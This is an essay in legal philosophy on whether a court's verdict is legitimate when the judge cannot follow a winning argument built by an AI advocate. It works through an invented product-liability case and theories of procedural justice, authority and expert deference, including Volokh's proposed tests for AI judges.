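# Legitimacy of verdicts when the tribunal cannot understand the winning arguments

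## What makes a verdict legitimate, and what it is not to understand an argument

A verdict is a court's decision in a dispute, and the state enforces it even against a party who is sure it is wrong. A verdict is legitimate when the tribunal (the judge, jury, panel or arbitrator who gives it) had the moral right to decide and to have its decision enforced, even if it decided mistakenly. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about where that right comes from. Some say it comes from the fairness of the trial, some from the trial's tendency to reach the right result, and some from reasons that people can understand. An ordinary trial offers a fair amount of all three, so the disagreement seldom matters in practice, but it would matter if a court found for a side whose argument nobody in the room could follow.

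In an invented case, Lena Marsh develops a scarring disease of the lungs and sues Ostrey, the company that made the ventilation unit in her flat. She claims that a coating inside the unit shed particles that made her ill. An AI system argues her case, and its argument on causation runs to 4,200 steps, drawing on factory records, airflow simulations, immunology and the medical histories of several thousand other tenants. Ostrey's own AI advocate attacks some three hundred of the steps. Marsh's advocate answers every attack, until Ostrey's has nothing left to add. The judge, who sits without a jury, reads for weeks and cannot follow the argument. Neither can Ostrey's directors or the reporters at the trial. The judge finds for Marsh and awards two million in damages, though no independent person knows whether the coating harmed her. She writes in her judgment that she cannot explain how the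 particles caused the disease, but thinks it more likely than not that they did, because Ostrey's advocate had every chance to refute the argument and failed.

The judge could not avoid favoring one side. As Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, judges must deliver a judgment even where the law has a gap. When the evidence falls short, rules on the burden of proof settle who loses, and here the burden lay on Marsh. If the judge had set the argument aside because she could not follow it, Ostrey would have won and Marsh would have lost a possibly sound claim.

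Courts have long heard arguments that laypeople cannot follow, but they could usually call someone who understood those arguments to explain them. AI systems are now entering legal work, and if one reasoned beyond any human expert, no person could explain its arguments to the court.

### Legitimate, correct, lawful, accepted

The Marsh verdict raises two separate moral questions, whether court officers may take the two million from Ostrey's account and whether Ostrey does wrong if it moves the money abroad before they arrive. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund treats the first kind of question as one of legitimacy and the second as one of authority. He defines legitimacy as the moral permissibility of issuing and enforcing a command "owing to the process by which" it came about, and authority as the moral power to put others under a duty by commanding them. The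 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) reports the view that legitimacy can exist without authority, so that a state may be permitted to issue commands its citizens have no obligation to obey.

Estlund models binding decisions on the jury trial. If a jury acquits a guilty man, his neighbours still have a duty not to punish him, and if it convicts an innocent one, the jailer still has a duty not to free him. If these duties held only when the jury was right, every jailer would have to act on his own opinion of each prisoner's guilt. So a mistaken verdict can be legitimate, though Estlund adds that there are limits. A correct verdict can also lack legitimacy. The Legal Theory Lexicon's *Legitimacy* (2005), an introduction for law students, gives the example of a court that decides by tossing a coin. Even if the party who deserved to win won the toss, people would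 still call the decision illegitimate.

So no later discovery about the coating could settle the question about Marsh. Even if a laboratory proved the particles harmless, the officers who collected the money might still have acted rightly. And proof that the particles were deadly would not show that the judge was entitled to decide as she did.

Democratic standing does not make an official's acts lawful. The Legal Theory Lexicon gives the example of President Truman, whose victory in the 1948 election did not settle whether the law allowed him to seize the steel mills during the Korean War. A verdict can also be lawful without being legitimate. If a legislature ordered courts to settle small claims by coin toss, a judge who tossed the coin would be obeying the law, but the loser would have the same complaint as before. In the Marsh case, we can suppose that the judge broke no rule of procedure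 or evidence. That strengthens her position, since officials who keep within their legal powers are usually on firmer moral ground than those who do not, but it leaves open whether the rules should let her decide in this way.

Acceptance is the easiest of these to measure and the easiest to mistake for legitimacy, partly because social scientists often use the same word for both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sociologist Max Weber held that a regime's legitimacy consists in its subjects' belief in it. *Legitimacy and the Constitution* (2005), by the American constitutional scholar Richard Fallon, distinguishes legal, sociological and moral uses of the word, which partly overlap. *Originalism and Legitimacy* (2020), a discussion of a book by Fallon, observes that anyone can report that a population regards its courts as legitimate without endorsing those courts.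 Calling the courts morally legitimate, however, does endorse them. "Perceived legitimacy" is the better name for the sociological fact. People may perceive legitimacy because they believe something false, for instance that the Marsh judge understood the argument. They may also fail to perceive it where it exists. The Legal Theory Lexicon allows that *Bush v. Gore*, which ended the disputed 2000 presidential election, could have been legitimate even though much of the public thought it was not.

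A generally legitimate institution can sometimes act illegitimately. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, notes that philosophers ask about the legitimacy of whole governments and of particular laws and decisions, and that there is probably no simple way to get from one to the other. So even if everyone agrees that the court which heard Marsh is legitimate, the judge's appointment and the court's good name do not answer Ostrey's complaint about how the judge decided this case.

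### Four ways of not understanding

"The judge could not follow the argument" can describe very different situations, and the case for or against the verdict changes with them.

The judge may simply have run out of time. At ten minutes a step, 4,200 steps take 700 hours, about four months of full-time reading. Courts have faced larger cases, such as *In Re Japanese Electronic Products Antitrust Litigation* (1980), a suit by American television makers against Japanese competitors that reached the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. Nine years of pre-trial disclosure had produced millions of documents and over 100,000 pages of depositions, and the trial judge expected the trial to last a year. If ten minutes a step were enough for Marsh's judge, the problem would be court budgets, and Ostrey could fairly demand that she be given the four months.

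But ten minutes is enough only for someone who already knows the chemistry and the immunology. Brinkmann describes a range of cases. He does not know the capital of the Gambia but could easily find out. Someone with a rusty undergraduate training in economics could, with effort, regain the ability to judge a claim about minimum wages. Brinkmann says quantum mechanics is out of his reach given his training and intellect, even if one can imagine a world in which he learned it. There is no sharp line along this range, and for a court the deadline for judgment largely determines where the line falls. If a judge would need six years of study to master an argument, she cannot follow it as far as the waiting parties are concerned.

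A tribunal may also be able to check an argument it does not understand. A person can confirm that 8,633 is not prime by multiplying 89 by 97, without knowing how anyone found those factors. Mathematicians use programs called proof assistants, which test every line of a formal proof against fixed rules, and a reader can learn this way that a theorem holds without understanding why. Here, an argument is checkable if the tribunal has some means of testing its correctness, whether or not the tribunal understands why it holds, and uncheckable otherwise.

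Marsh's argument might be checkable in part. A program could confirm that each of the 4,200 conclusions follows from the steps before it, but the court would need measurements to check premises about the world, such as the size of the particles or the accuracy of the tenants' records. If the argument implies that Marsh's stored tissue samples contain a certain compound, a laboratory appointed by the judge could look for it. Finding the compound would support the conclusion, though rival explanations might also predict it. Whether an argument is checkable thus depends on the argument and on the tribunal's resources, such as access to a laboratory and a program it trusts.

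A tribunal that cannot test an argument can still assess whoever is making it. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Much of what experts say is esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true, either because she doesn't know the vocabulary or because she understands the sentence but has no way to assess it. She also cannot tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. She therefore cannot have direct justification, which requires good grounds for believing the premises and the ability to see that they support the conclusion. Goldman argues that she may still have indirect justification, meaning reasons of her own to think that an expert has good reasons. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, for example, she can infer that the first probably knows more and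 is therefore more likely to be right.

Other indirect evidence includes the experts' past record, their credentials, their interests and biases, and the agreement of further experts. Goldman cautions that quick, smooth replies may come from coaching as well as mastery, and that agreement adds little if the people who agree merely repeat a leader, like the followers of a guru. By the same reasoning, if a hundred copies of one AI system endorsed Marsh's argument, their agreement would add little to the first copy's endorsement.

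The judge in the Marsh case decided on indirect grounds, which are weaker for her than for Goldman's novice. Goldman infers greater expertise from a good performance, and a higher chance of endorsing the truth from greater expertise. His experts hold the views they defend, but an advocate defends whichever side hired it, and Marsh's advocate might have argued just as well for Ostrey. Its win-loss record has a similar flaw, because it shows skill at winning, and courts rarely learn afterwards who was right. The judge's inference works only if a true case is easier to defend than a false one against a capable opponent. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim, and she offered no evidence for it.

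The last possibility is that the judge wrongly believes that she understands. Suppose that Marsh's advocate had given her a clear ten-page summary, and that she had written a confident judgment based on it. If the argument fails at step 2,907 and the summary skipped that step, her confidence is unfounded. The usual remedy for complexity, simplification, makes this mistake hard to avoid. In *Financial Securities Litigation*, decided in 1979, a different federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, refused to accept that any civil case was too complex for a jury. It relied largely on counsel, whose job is to make a mass of information understandable to laypeople, and on tools such as summaries of voluminous records. Those tools work when the simplified version is faithful, but a tribunal that needs a simplified version is badly placed to tell whether it is. Experiments in which weaker judges decide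 between stronger advocates are partly meant to measure how often such judges go wrong.

This failure is the hardest to catch. A judge who knows she cannot follow the steps may ask for a test, appoint an expert or say so in her judgment, as Marsh's judge did. A judge who wrongly thinks she can follow them will do none of this, and her written reasons may read just like those of a judge who understood everything.

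### Who fails to understand

In the *Japanese Electronic Products* case, the Third Circuit held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, rules out trial by a jury that cannot decide with a reasonable understanding of the evidence and the law. It reasoned that such a jury does not reliably guard against error and cannot base its decision on evidence and law it does not understand. The Ninth Circuit had assumed, without deciding, that there might be a right to a competent fact-finder, but denied that juries were incompetent. The two courts disagreed more about what jurors can do than about what a tribunal ought to do.

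The Third Circuit's remedy was to give the case to a judge. It conceded that a lawsuit might be too complex for a judge as well, and said that such a suit would challenge "the basic capacity of our system of civil litigation". The court put off that problem until such a suit arose, and Marsh's lawsuit would be one.

Losing parties and the public already often fail to understand the arguments that decide a case, and this causes no crisis. An inventor may lose a patent case on chemistry that she never understood, though her lawyers and the judge followed it well enough. Linna and Linna want more than a judge who understands. Their functional requirements for a legitimate legal system include that the reasoning behind a judgment be accessible and understandable, and that the parties, through the appeal courts, and the public be able to scrutinise it. The Marsh judgment meets this demand in an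 odd way. Anyone can understand the reason the judge gave, which was that Ostrey's advocate ran out of answers, but nobody can examine the causal argument on which the damages depend.

Conversely, Ostrey's engineers might see exactly where the argument fails but be unable to make the judge see it. Ostrey would then have a different complaint from a party that couldn't follow the argument, and probably a more bitter one.

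### Where the answers divide

There are five main answers to whether the Marsh verdict is legitimate. The first is that a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal is enough. The second is that a verdict is legitimate if the method used to reach it gets cases right often enough. The third, Estlund's epistemic proceduralism, combines the first two. It holds that a verdict binds because it comes from a procedure that all qualified people, meaning everyone whose objections carry moral weight, can accept as tending to get things right. The fourth is that a tribunal must understand the reasons it acts on. The fifth is that citizens must be able to follow the justification. Brinkmann disputes this last requirement, arguing that a government can be legitimate even if ordinary observers cannot know that it is.

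The Legal Theory Lexicon suggests that conceptions of legitimacy may complement one another, so a decision could be legitimate in one sense and not in another. That is a sensible account of the word, but the question of whether the officers at Ostrey's bank may take the money still has a yes-or-no answer.

Small changes to the facts show where the views disagree. If the judge tosses a coin while both sides watch, the method is impartial and gives each party an equal chance, so anyone who relies on fairness alone must object to it on some ground other than inaccuracy. Suppose instead that judges who decide as Marsh's judge did are right in 97 cases of 100, while judges who accept only what they can follow are right in 80. Someone who cares about outcomes will prefer the first method. Someone who thinks a tribunal must act on reasons it understands will still object, and will have to explain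 why seventeen more litigants in every 100 cases should wrongly lose. Estlund would also ask whether Ostrey has to accept the claim that the method is so reliable. Finally, if the judge is a prodigy who follows all 4,200 steps, and no one else can, the demand that the tribunal understand is met, but Ostrey and the public know no more than they did before.

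## The view that a fair procedure is enough

The simplest defence of the Marsh verdict is that the trial was fair. The judge had no stake in the result, both sides said all they had to say, and a party who loses under those conditions has no grounds for complaint. Whether this is enough depends on what a trial is for. Most discussions start from the political philosopher John Rawls's classification of procedures in *A Theory of Justice* (1999).

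### Cakes, trials and bets

To divide a cake equally among several people, Rawls has one of them cut it and take the last piece. The cutter knows that the others will leave him the smallest slice, so he makes the slices equal. Anyone can say what the right outcome is before choosing a procedure, and this procedure is sure to produce it if the cutter can cut accurately and wants as much cake as he can get. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice, and thinks it rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

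A criminal trial also has a right outcome, which is that the court convicts the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no rules of procedure and evidence can guarantee this outcome, and a court may follow the law exactly and still convict an innocent man. Rawls therefore classes the trial as imperfect procedural justice, in which there is an independent standard for the right result but no procedure sure to meet it. Marsh's civil suit belongs in the same class, because the coating either scarred her lungs or did not.

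Gambling has no independent standard for the right outcome. If people freely make fair bets and nobody cheats, then however the money ends up divided among them, the division is fair, or at any rate not unfair. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice. He adds that the bets must actually have taken place. Almost any distribution could have come from some series of fair bets, so that possibility alone doesn't justify it.

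Those who think a fair hearing is enough compare a trial to a fair bet, where any result is fair because the procedure was. On this view, nobody needs to ask whether the verdict was correct. Rawls, however, holds that a criminal trial can be conducted fairly and still reach the wrong verdict, because whether the defendant is guilty does not depend on the procedure.

### When nobody can check the outcome

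The Marsh case does, however, remove something Rawls took for granted, which is that one may reasonably expect courts to reach the right result most of the time. In ordinary courts that expectation can have some basis, because people learn which kinds of evidence mislead when a witness recants or a DNA test frees a prisoner. If courts decided every case on arguments like Marsh's, and nobody could check any of the results, people would stop learning this. There would still be a standard of liability, but no one could say how often courts met it.

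The rules on proof do not solve this problem. The Canadian legal scholar Nayha Acharya points out in *Adjudicating Uncertain Facts* (2019) that civil courts, which decide on the balance of probabilities, tolerate up to a 50% risk of error. But the risk stays within that limit only if the judge's estimates of probability are sound. If a judge's sense of what is probable has little to do with whether the argument works, she can believe in every case that the winner is more likely to be right and still be wrong more than half the time.

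Such a trial may seem to have become pure procedure in practice, because if no one can use the standard to catch an error or compare two courts, people can assess only whether the judge followed the rules. Rawls's wording may seem to support this view, since he says that in pure procedural justice there is no criterion by which an outcome "can be known to be just".

But pure procedural justice requires that there be no standard for the right outcome apart from the procedure, and here there is one, even if people cannot apply it. Marsh fell ill before the trial, and the judge's ruling could not change the cause. After a fair poker game, no discovery could show that the wrong player has the money, but laboratory research might one day show that the wrong party won Marsh's suit. Even if it never does, it would make sense to look. If the trial were like the poker game, a verdict for Ostrey would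 have been exactly as just as the verdict for Marsh, and neither of them believes that.

A question can also have a right answer even when someone has the final say on it. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* describes how the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart contrasted courts with a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. Hart accepted that judges have some discretion, because the law has gaps, but he denied that the law is whatever they say it is.

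A subtler attempt to treat trials as pure procedure starts from the right to compensation. Acharya discusses a suggestion by the American procedure scholar Robert Bone that a legislature may give injured people only a right to what appropriate procedures deliver, including the risk of error. A deserving plaintiff who loses after a proper trial would then have suffered no wrong. Acharya disagrees and sides with the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that such a plaintiff suffers an injustice even if the mistake was innocent and nobody ever discovers it. This seems right, because calling the plaintiff "deserving" already applies a standard other than the verdict. A built-in risk of error is also much easier to accept when someone has an idea of how large it is.

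Proceduralists also have their own reason not to treat the trial as pure procedure. Monaghan (2022) notes in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism* that a pure procedure cannot fail to reach the correct outcome, because no standard outside the procedure determines which outcome is correct. So anyone who treats the trial this way has to give up the claim that a mistaken verdict can still bind, which is much of the procedural view's appeal. The Marsh trial remains a case of imperfect procedural justice, but no one knows how imperfect it is.

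### The case for relying on procedure

A better defence accepts that there is a right answer and starts from the fact that people do not have it. In *Procedural Justice* (2004), the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asks how a judgment can bind people who believe, or even know, that it is wrong. Its correctness cannot be what binds them, so he concludes that "only just procedures can confer legitimate authority on incorrect outcomes."

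Estlund's point about the jailer also holds for Ostrey's bank, which cannot try the case again before it releases the money. But the bank can find out whether a court with the power to decide heard the parties, and whether the time for appeal has passed. This argument gets stronger as cases get harder to understand, because the procedure may be the only part of the Marsh trial that everyone can inspect.

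More evidence might not produce agreement. Solum argues that disputes arise even among people who want to obey the law, because nobody knows all the facts and all the law, legal rules are too general to settle every case in advance, and people favour their own interests. If a still more powerful AI system gave an opinion on Marsh's lungs, the losing side would ask why it should trust that system, but a court can end the dispute even if the two sides still disagree.

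A fair hearing also treats the parties as equals. Solum quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who observes that people distinguish losing from being treated unfairly, and connect unfair treatment with not being taken seriously as persons. The civil standard of proof fits the idea of equal treatment because, as Acharya notes, it divides the risk of error equally between the parties.

Another argument appeals to finality. Acharya describes an Ontario rule that a party who wants to bring new evidence on appeal must show that it could not have produced the evidence at trial with reasonable diligence. Acharya argues that if the later discovery of a factual error could cancel a judgment's authority, no judgment would have any, because almost every judgment runs some risk of error. This goes too far, since courts sometimes quash a conviction when new evidence turns up, and other convictions keep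 their force. But a judgment does have to bind while there is only a possibility that it is mistaken, or Marsh could never safely spend her damages.

A final verdict is easier to accept when a second court has had a real chance to find any mistakes. In Marsh's case, an appeal court would understand the argument no better than the trial judge did. It could check that she had followed the rules, but her ruling on causation would in effect be final as soon as she made it.

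These writers do not claim that treating both sides alike is enough to make a verdict legitimate. Acharya says that flipping a coin would not be enough, and describes proper procedure as one necessary condition of legitimacy among others. Estlund's combined view tries to meet the coin-flip objection. Solum says that no amount of participation would make a sham trial legitimate. He also thinks a just procedure must strike a reasonable balance between accuracy and the burdens it imposes, since a system that was always right but took up each litigant's whole life would be monstrous. A court that cannot tell how accurate it is will struggle to show that it has struck that balance.

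### Whether accuracy and fairness can be separated

The Marsh verdict would be easier to defend if accuracy and fairness were ultimately the same thing. Sarah Summers (2023), in *The Epistemic Ambitions of the Criminal Trial*, comes close to saying that they are. She writes mainly about criminal cases, though part of her argument covers courts in general. She holds that a proceeding is a trial partly because an impartial judge supervises it. A biased tribunal's verdict therefore fails as a legal verdict, and we cannot call it a good outcome reached in a bad way. The fact-finder must believe "in the right way", and a conviction is wrongful whenever the fact-finder did not form the belief in guilt correctly. But Summers rejects purely procedural theories as too narrow, and argues that the state may punish only if it knows that the accused is guilty.

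The German criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend (2023) replied in the same journal with *Accuracy and fairness*. He agrees that a just judgment needs both accurate findings and a fair trial, but he treats them as separate requirements. A court that denied the defendant a lawyer may still have found out what happened. If a murder victim's family sues the killer, a civil court can establish the same killing under different rules. Fairness and accuracy can also conflict. Courts exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, let some witnesses refuse to testify and protect private conversations, and each of these rules can keep them from the facts. Weigend compares a trial to a football match, where the players' aim is to score more goals than the other team and obeying the rules makes the win legitimate.

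Weigend's vocabulary is better for verdicts that nobody can check, because it lets an observer say that the Marsh trial was fair and that no one knows whether the result was accurate. Summers uses "legal truth" to mean truth established by the proper process, which makes it easy to call the finding true and forget that its accuracy is unknown. But a fair hearing does not settle whether the judge came to believe the finding in the right way. Because Ostrey's advocate ran out of objections, Marsh's judge believed that the coating caused the disease, and that may not be the right way to come to believe it.

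Summers also says that legal proceedings must be able to win public acceptance of both the process and the verdict. Weigend imagines two cases in which only one of these seems acceptable. In the first, a defendant had no competent lawyer but was convicted on persuasive evidence, including his own admission. In the second, the court acquitted a defendant because it had to disregard his detailed confession. Weigend guesses that the public would find the conviction more acceptable. If he is right, a fair procedure may do less to reconcile people to a verdict than proceduralists hope, though he concludes only that public acceptance is not a safe argument in difficult cases. Studies of perceived fairness provide more direct evidence on this question than his guess does.

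### Whether the judge heard Ostrey

Every version of the procedural view requires the court to hear both sides. Solum requires at least notice of the case and an opportunity to be heard, and he wants the participation to be meaningful. Summers adopts the legal theorist Lon Fuller's idea that a litigant must have a protected opportunity to present proofs and arguments for a decision in his favour. A judge who slept through the trial would deny Ostrey that opportunity, and so would a judge who did not know the language of the pleadings and refused an interpreter.

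Marsh's judge stayed awake and read for weeks, but she could not tell a good objection from a bad one. Suppose one of Ostrey's three hundred objections was sound, and Marsh's advocate met it with fluent nonsense. The judge would have noted an objection and an answer, as she did for all the others, and given the sound objection the same weight as the worst one.

A defender of the verdict can reply that the objections did count, because the judge might have found for Ostrey if Marsh's advocate had left some of them unanswered. This is true, and it is more than a coin toss would have given Ostrey. But it means that the outcome depended on which advocate could keep answering. Solum objects to this idea of fairness in discussing the metaphor of the level playing field. In sport, he argues, the field should be level so that the athletes' skill decides the match, but nobody thinks that the lawyers'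 skill should decide a lawsuit. He adds that a poker player who loses $10,000 chose to play by those rules, whereas a defendant who refuses to take part in a lawsuit loses by default.

Consent would therefore make a difference. If Marsh and Ostrey had agreed in advance to arbitration in which the side whose advocate first ran out of answers would lose, Ostrey could hardly complain about the method afterwards. There would still be a fact about the particles, but the parties would have agreed not to pursue it. But Marsh sued Ostrey in a public court, and Ostrey never agreed to such a method.

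Ostrey's directors had little part even in running their own side of the hearing. Solum quotes Bone, who explains that a day in court matters because it lets people make their own choices about how to fight their case. Clients often leave tactics to their lawyers, but a lawyer can explain what is at stake in pressing one point and dropping another. The directors could not follow the argument well enough to make that choice, so they left it to the advocate they had hired.

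Acharya holds that proper procedure includes weighing the evidence against the correct standard of proof, and that a judge who applies the wrong standard invalidates her finding even if it is accurate. Marsh's judge used the correct standard, but she applied it to the exchange between the advocates, because that was all she could assess. Proceduralists will have to decide whether she weighed the evidence by doing this or did something else in its place. If a fair procedure consists only of what a visitor in the gallery could see, such as an impartial judge and equal time for both sides, then the officers may take Ostrey's money. If it includes the weighing, Ostrey can object on the proceduralists' own terms that part of its trial never took place.

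Weigend thinks a judgment resolves a conflict best when it can convince the parties and the public because the judges visibly tried in good faith to find out the facts. A visitor could partly see such an effort, and it still has to do with the truth. Suppose a laboratory could have looked for the compound in Marsh's stored tissue, and the judge never asked it to. Ostrey would have a good complaint about the procedure, whatever the test would have shown. A judge who ordered every available test, appointed her own expert and still could not follow the argument would have a much better claim to Ostrey's obedience, even though she might know no more than the first judge about what had scarred Marsh's lungs.

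## The view that reliable outcomes are enough

Marsh may not care how hard the judge tried. She sued because she believes a coating ruined her lungs, and if it did, even the most scrupulous trial would have failed her if it found for Ostrey. People who think reliable outcomes are enough start from complaints like this. They hold that courts exist to give people what they are owed, and that a verdict is binding because the court's way of deciding usually picks the right winner. On this view, whether anyone can follow the winning argument matters only if it affects how often courts make mistakes.

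People accept medical treatments that work reliably even when no one can explain how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain, and few people think they should have withheld it.

If judges who accept only what they can follow were right in 80% of lawsuits like Marsh's, and her judge's method were right in 97%, their approach would make 1,700 more people wrongly lose in every 10,000 cases. It would be hard to tell those people that they lost because their judges insisted on understanding the arguments.

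### Doing better by following

The best-known theory behind this view is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's normal justification thesis. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, as the philosopher Stephen Darwall restates it in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), is that one person normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by treating the first's directives as binding.

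In the Marsh case, the reasons that already apply are those Ostrey had before the trial. If the coating scarred Marsh's lungs, Ostrey ought to have compensated her whether or not she sued. But Ostrey is a poor judge of whether it did, because it stands to lose two million. If it pays whenever a reliable court tells it to, it will do what it ought to more often than if it relies on its own opinion. It has to pay even when it disagrees with the court, because paying only when it agrees would mean relying on its own opinion again.

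*The Service Conception* lists the thesis as only one of Raz's conditions for authority. Raz also accepts that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly, but the cause of a lung disease is hardly one of them.

The thesis can give a court authority over some people and not others. Suppose a chemist at Ostrey really can see that step 2,907 of the argument fails. She would do better to trust herself than the court, so on this point the court has no authority over her, though it may have authority over the directors. This is awkward, because a court's verdict is supposed to bind everyone. A defender of Raz can answer that most people who feel sure they have found such a mistake are wrong, especially if they work for the losing side. A company that always obeyed would then do better than one that obeyed except when its own staff felt sure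 they had found a mistake. But this answer works only if the court is good at deciding such cases.

Darwall objects that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. If an investor would do better by always taking a friend's advice, she has a good reason to take it. But the friend cannot demand that she take it or call her to account if she doesn't, and courts do both. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that Raz's thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. According to *The Limits of Razian Authority*, he objects that it does not rule out rational and expert dictators. Estlund similarly replies that expertise does not by itself entitle anyone to rule.

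These objections concern who gets to decide. Marsh's judge was lawfully appointed, so her claim to office did not rest on knowing best. A defender of the outcome view can therefore accept that a court's standing must come from something other than reliable outcomes, and claim only that a court with that standing may use whatever method gets the most cases right.

### Judging a judge by its output

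In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), a thought experiment about AI judges, the American law professor Eugene Volokh argues that we should assess such systems by their output, however they work inside. If a program diagnoses diseases reliably enough, he says, we should use it whether or not we want to call it intelligent, and he thinks the same applies to judging.

Volokh would test whether a program is good enough by entering it in a competition with, say, ten average performers. All would do the same ten tasks, and experts would mark the work without knowing which contestant was the computer. He calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average person it would replace. An AI Supreme Court justice would have to match the usual candidates for that job, who are mostly respected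 appeal judges.

For questions of law, Volokh would ask experts which opinions persuade them. People disagree about the correct legal answer, but a reader persuaded by an opinion already believes its result is correct. Volokh would choose retired judges as the experts because they have spent decades resisting clever lawyers. Questions of fact need a different test, using recorded testimony, documents and forensic summaries from cases where the organisers are confident they know the truth. They might know it because conclusive evidence turned up later, or because they hold some of the evidence back from the contestants.

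The dispute between Marsh and Ostrey was about causation, which is a question of fact. The judge's method would therefore have to give correct answers in cases where the answers are known. Persuading a panel of retired judges with the 4,200 steps would not count as passing that test.

Once a program has passed the test, Volokh would promote it from drafting opinions to deciding cases. He compares this to a law firm, where the partners check everything a junior lawyer writes until they judge her reliable overall and stop checking. A verdict's legitimacy would then rest on the track record of the method that produced it, and nobody would need to examine the verdict itself.

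Volokh adds the condition that an AI judge must write opinions explaining its decisions, and must do so more often than human judges, who frequently issue one-line rulings. People may trust a human judge's character or oath, but Volokh says only written justifications could make us accept an AI judge's decisions. He admits that these justifications may not match how the program reached its result. He thinks human judges have a similar problem, since they often cannot say with confidence why they believed one witness over another.

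This condition is less useful for findings of fact than for rulings on law. A lawyer can check an opinion about a statute against the statute, however the program produced it. But a fluent ten-page opinion on Marsh's lungs could satisfy the condition and still omit the step where the argument fails. Volokh says that an explanation is not strictly necessary to prove that an AI system finds facts well, though the public may need one before it finds the system credible. For factual questions, the condition mainly supports perceived legitimacy, and the evidence of reliability has to come from the test cases.

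### Asking what the experts believe

The American evidence scholar Edward Cheng argues that courts should rely on people who can judge the science. Since the US Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* in 1993, federal judges have decided whether an expert's testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear. In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng (2022) argues that judges are not competent to do this. Courts call experts because judges and jurors do not know the field, but when the experts disagree, courts expect those same judges and jurors to choose between them. The judge Learned Hand described this problem more than a century ago.

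One solution is to teach the judge and jury enough to decide for themselves. Cheng thinks American law mostly assumes this works, but he considers trials far too short for it. He writes that jurors may not need 10,000 hours to assess scientific evidence but surely need more than ten. He cites psychological experiments in which judges admitted expert evidence at the same rate whether or not the underlying study was valid.

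The other way out is deference, which Cheng would build into the question the court asks. In a suit over a drug, the court would ask whether the scientific community believes that the drug causes the disease, rather than whether it does. He expects critics to say that such a court abdicates its role as an independent finder of fact. He replies that deferring to superior knowledge is sensible and inevitable, and that parts of the law already require it. In medical malpractice cases, for example, jurors must defer to experts on the standard of care. Cheng, Currier and Hampton (2023) point out in *Embracing Deference* that the same puzzle arises for judges who sit without a jury, as Marsh's judge did.

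Like Raz, Cheng compares how well people do by following someone else with how well they do alone. His rule would also give Marsh's judge a question she could answer, since she could learn what lung specialists believe from review articles, surveys or testimony about the state of the field.

But if no specialist can follow the argument about the coating, the specialists may have no view on it. The judge would then have to find that the scientific community does not believe the coating causes the disease, and Marsh, who has the burden of proof, would lose. A court that followed this rule would never act on knowledge that human experts did not yet share. That might be wise, but someone who cares only about outcomes could not endorse it without knowing how often arguments like Marsh's are right.

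### From cases with known answers to cases without

Doctors who prescribed aspirin could see whether their patients' pain went away, but nobody can see whether the Marsh verdict was right, so its defenders have to rely on the method's record in other cases. A case is checkable if someone can establish independently which side should have won. Suppose that 80% of a tribunal's cases are checkable and that it gets 95% of them right. Its overall accuracy is 95% if it does equally well in the remaining 20%, but only 86% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%) if it does no better than a coin toss in those cases.

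The true figure could lie anywhere between 86% and 95%, and the tribunal's record cannot narrow that range because it includes only checkable cases. Even a record of 100,000 checkable cases would only make the 95% figure more precise, without adding any information about the other cases. The range widens as the share of uncheckable cases grows.

| Accuracy in uncheckable cases | Overall accuracy if 20% of cases are uncheckable | Overall accuracy if 50% are uncheckable |
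| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 70% | 90% | 82.5% |
| 50% | 86% | 72.5% |
| 30% | 82% | 62.5% |

The last row is possible because a tribunal can do worse than a coin toss. If false arguments are easier to make convincing than true ones when nobody can test them, the side that deserves to lose could win most of the time.

An overall accuracy of 86% should not reassure Ostrey, whose case was one of the uncheckable ones. The relevant figure is the tribunal's accuracy in those cases, which might be 95% or 50% or less. The overall figure would matter more if courts had to use one method for every case, but they don't. Suppose a judge could be right in 60% of uncheckable cases simply by finding against whoever has the burden of proof. A court that did this, and kept the tribunal's method for the checkable cases, would be right 88% of the time overall. That is better than using the tribunal's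 method throughout only if the method is right in fewer than 60% of uncheckable cases. Nobody knows whether it is, and in practice nobody would know the 60% figure either.

A tribunal may do well in checkable cases partly because people can check the claims, so there is reason to expect its accuracy to drop when they can't. If a laboratory can test a claim about particle size, an advocate who makes a false one will probably lose. If nobody can test it, the other side has to refute it by argument alone, before a judge who cannot tell a good refutation from a bad one. So the 95% measures the judge, the advocates and the laboratory together. Volokh's law firm faces less of a problem, because a new partner keeps doing the kind of work that the other partners reviewed before they promoted her.

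Volokh grants in a footnote that his test cases would not be entirely representative, because many factual disputes have no sure answer against which to test a judge. But if an AI judge does as well as human judges where the answer is known, he asks, why should we have less confidence in it than in them where the answer is unclear? This is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that human courts do better in unclear cases, since human judges' accuracy there is just as hard to measure. But not knowing how accurate either is gives us no reason to think they are equally accurate. People also have long experience of how human judgment goes wrong when witnesses lie or documents are missing, and much less experience of how AI-built arguments go wrong.

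Volokh's idea of holding back evidence would help more, because a verdict can be checked even when the winning argument can't. Suppose a tissue test has settled what caused a patient's disease. Researchers could hide the result, let two AI advocates argue about the cause before a judge who cannot follow them, and then compare her verdict with the test. Doing this hundreds of times would show how well the Marsh judge's method works in conditions close to her own. Experiments in which weaker judges decide between stronger AI debaters have a similar design, because the researchers know answers that the judges don't.

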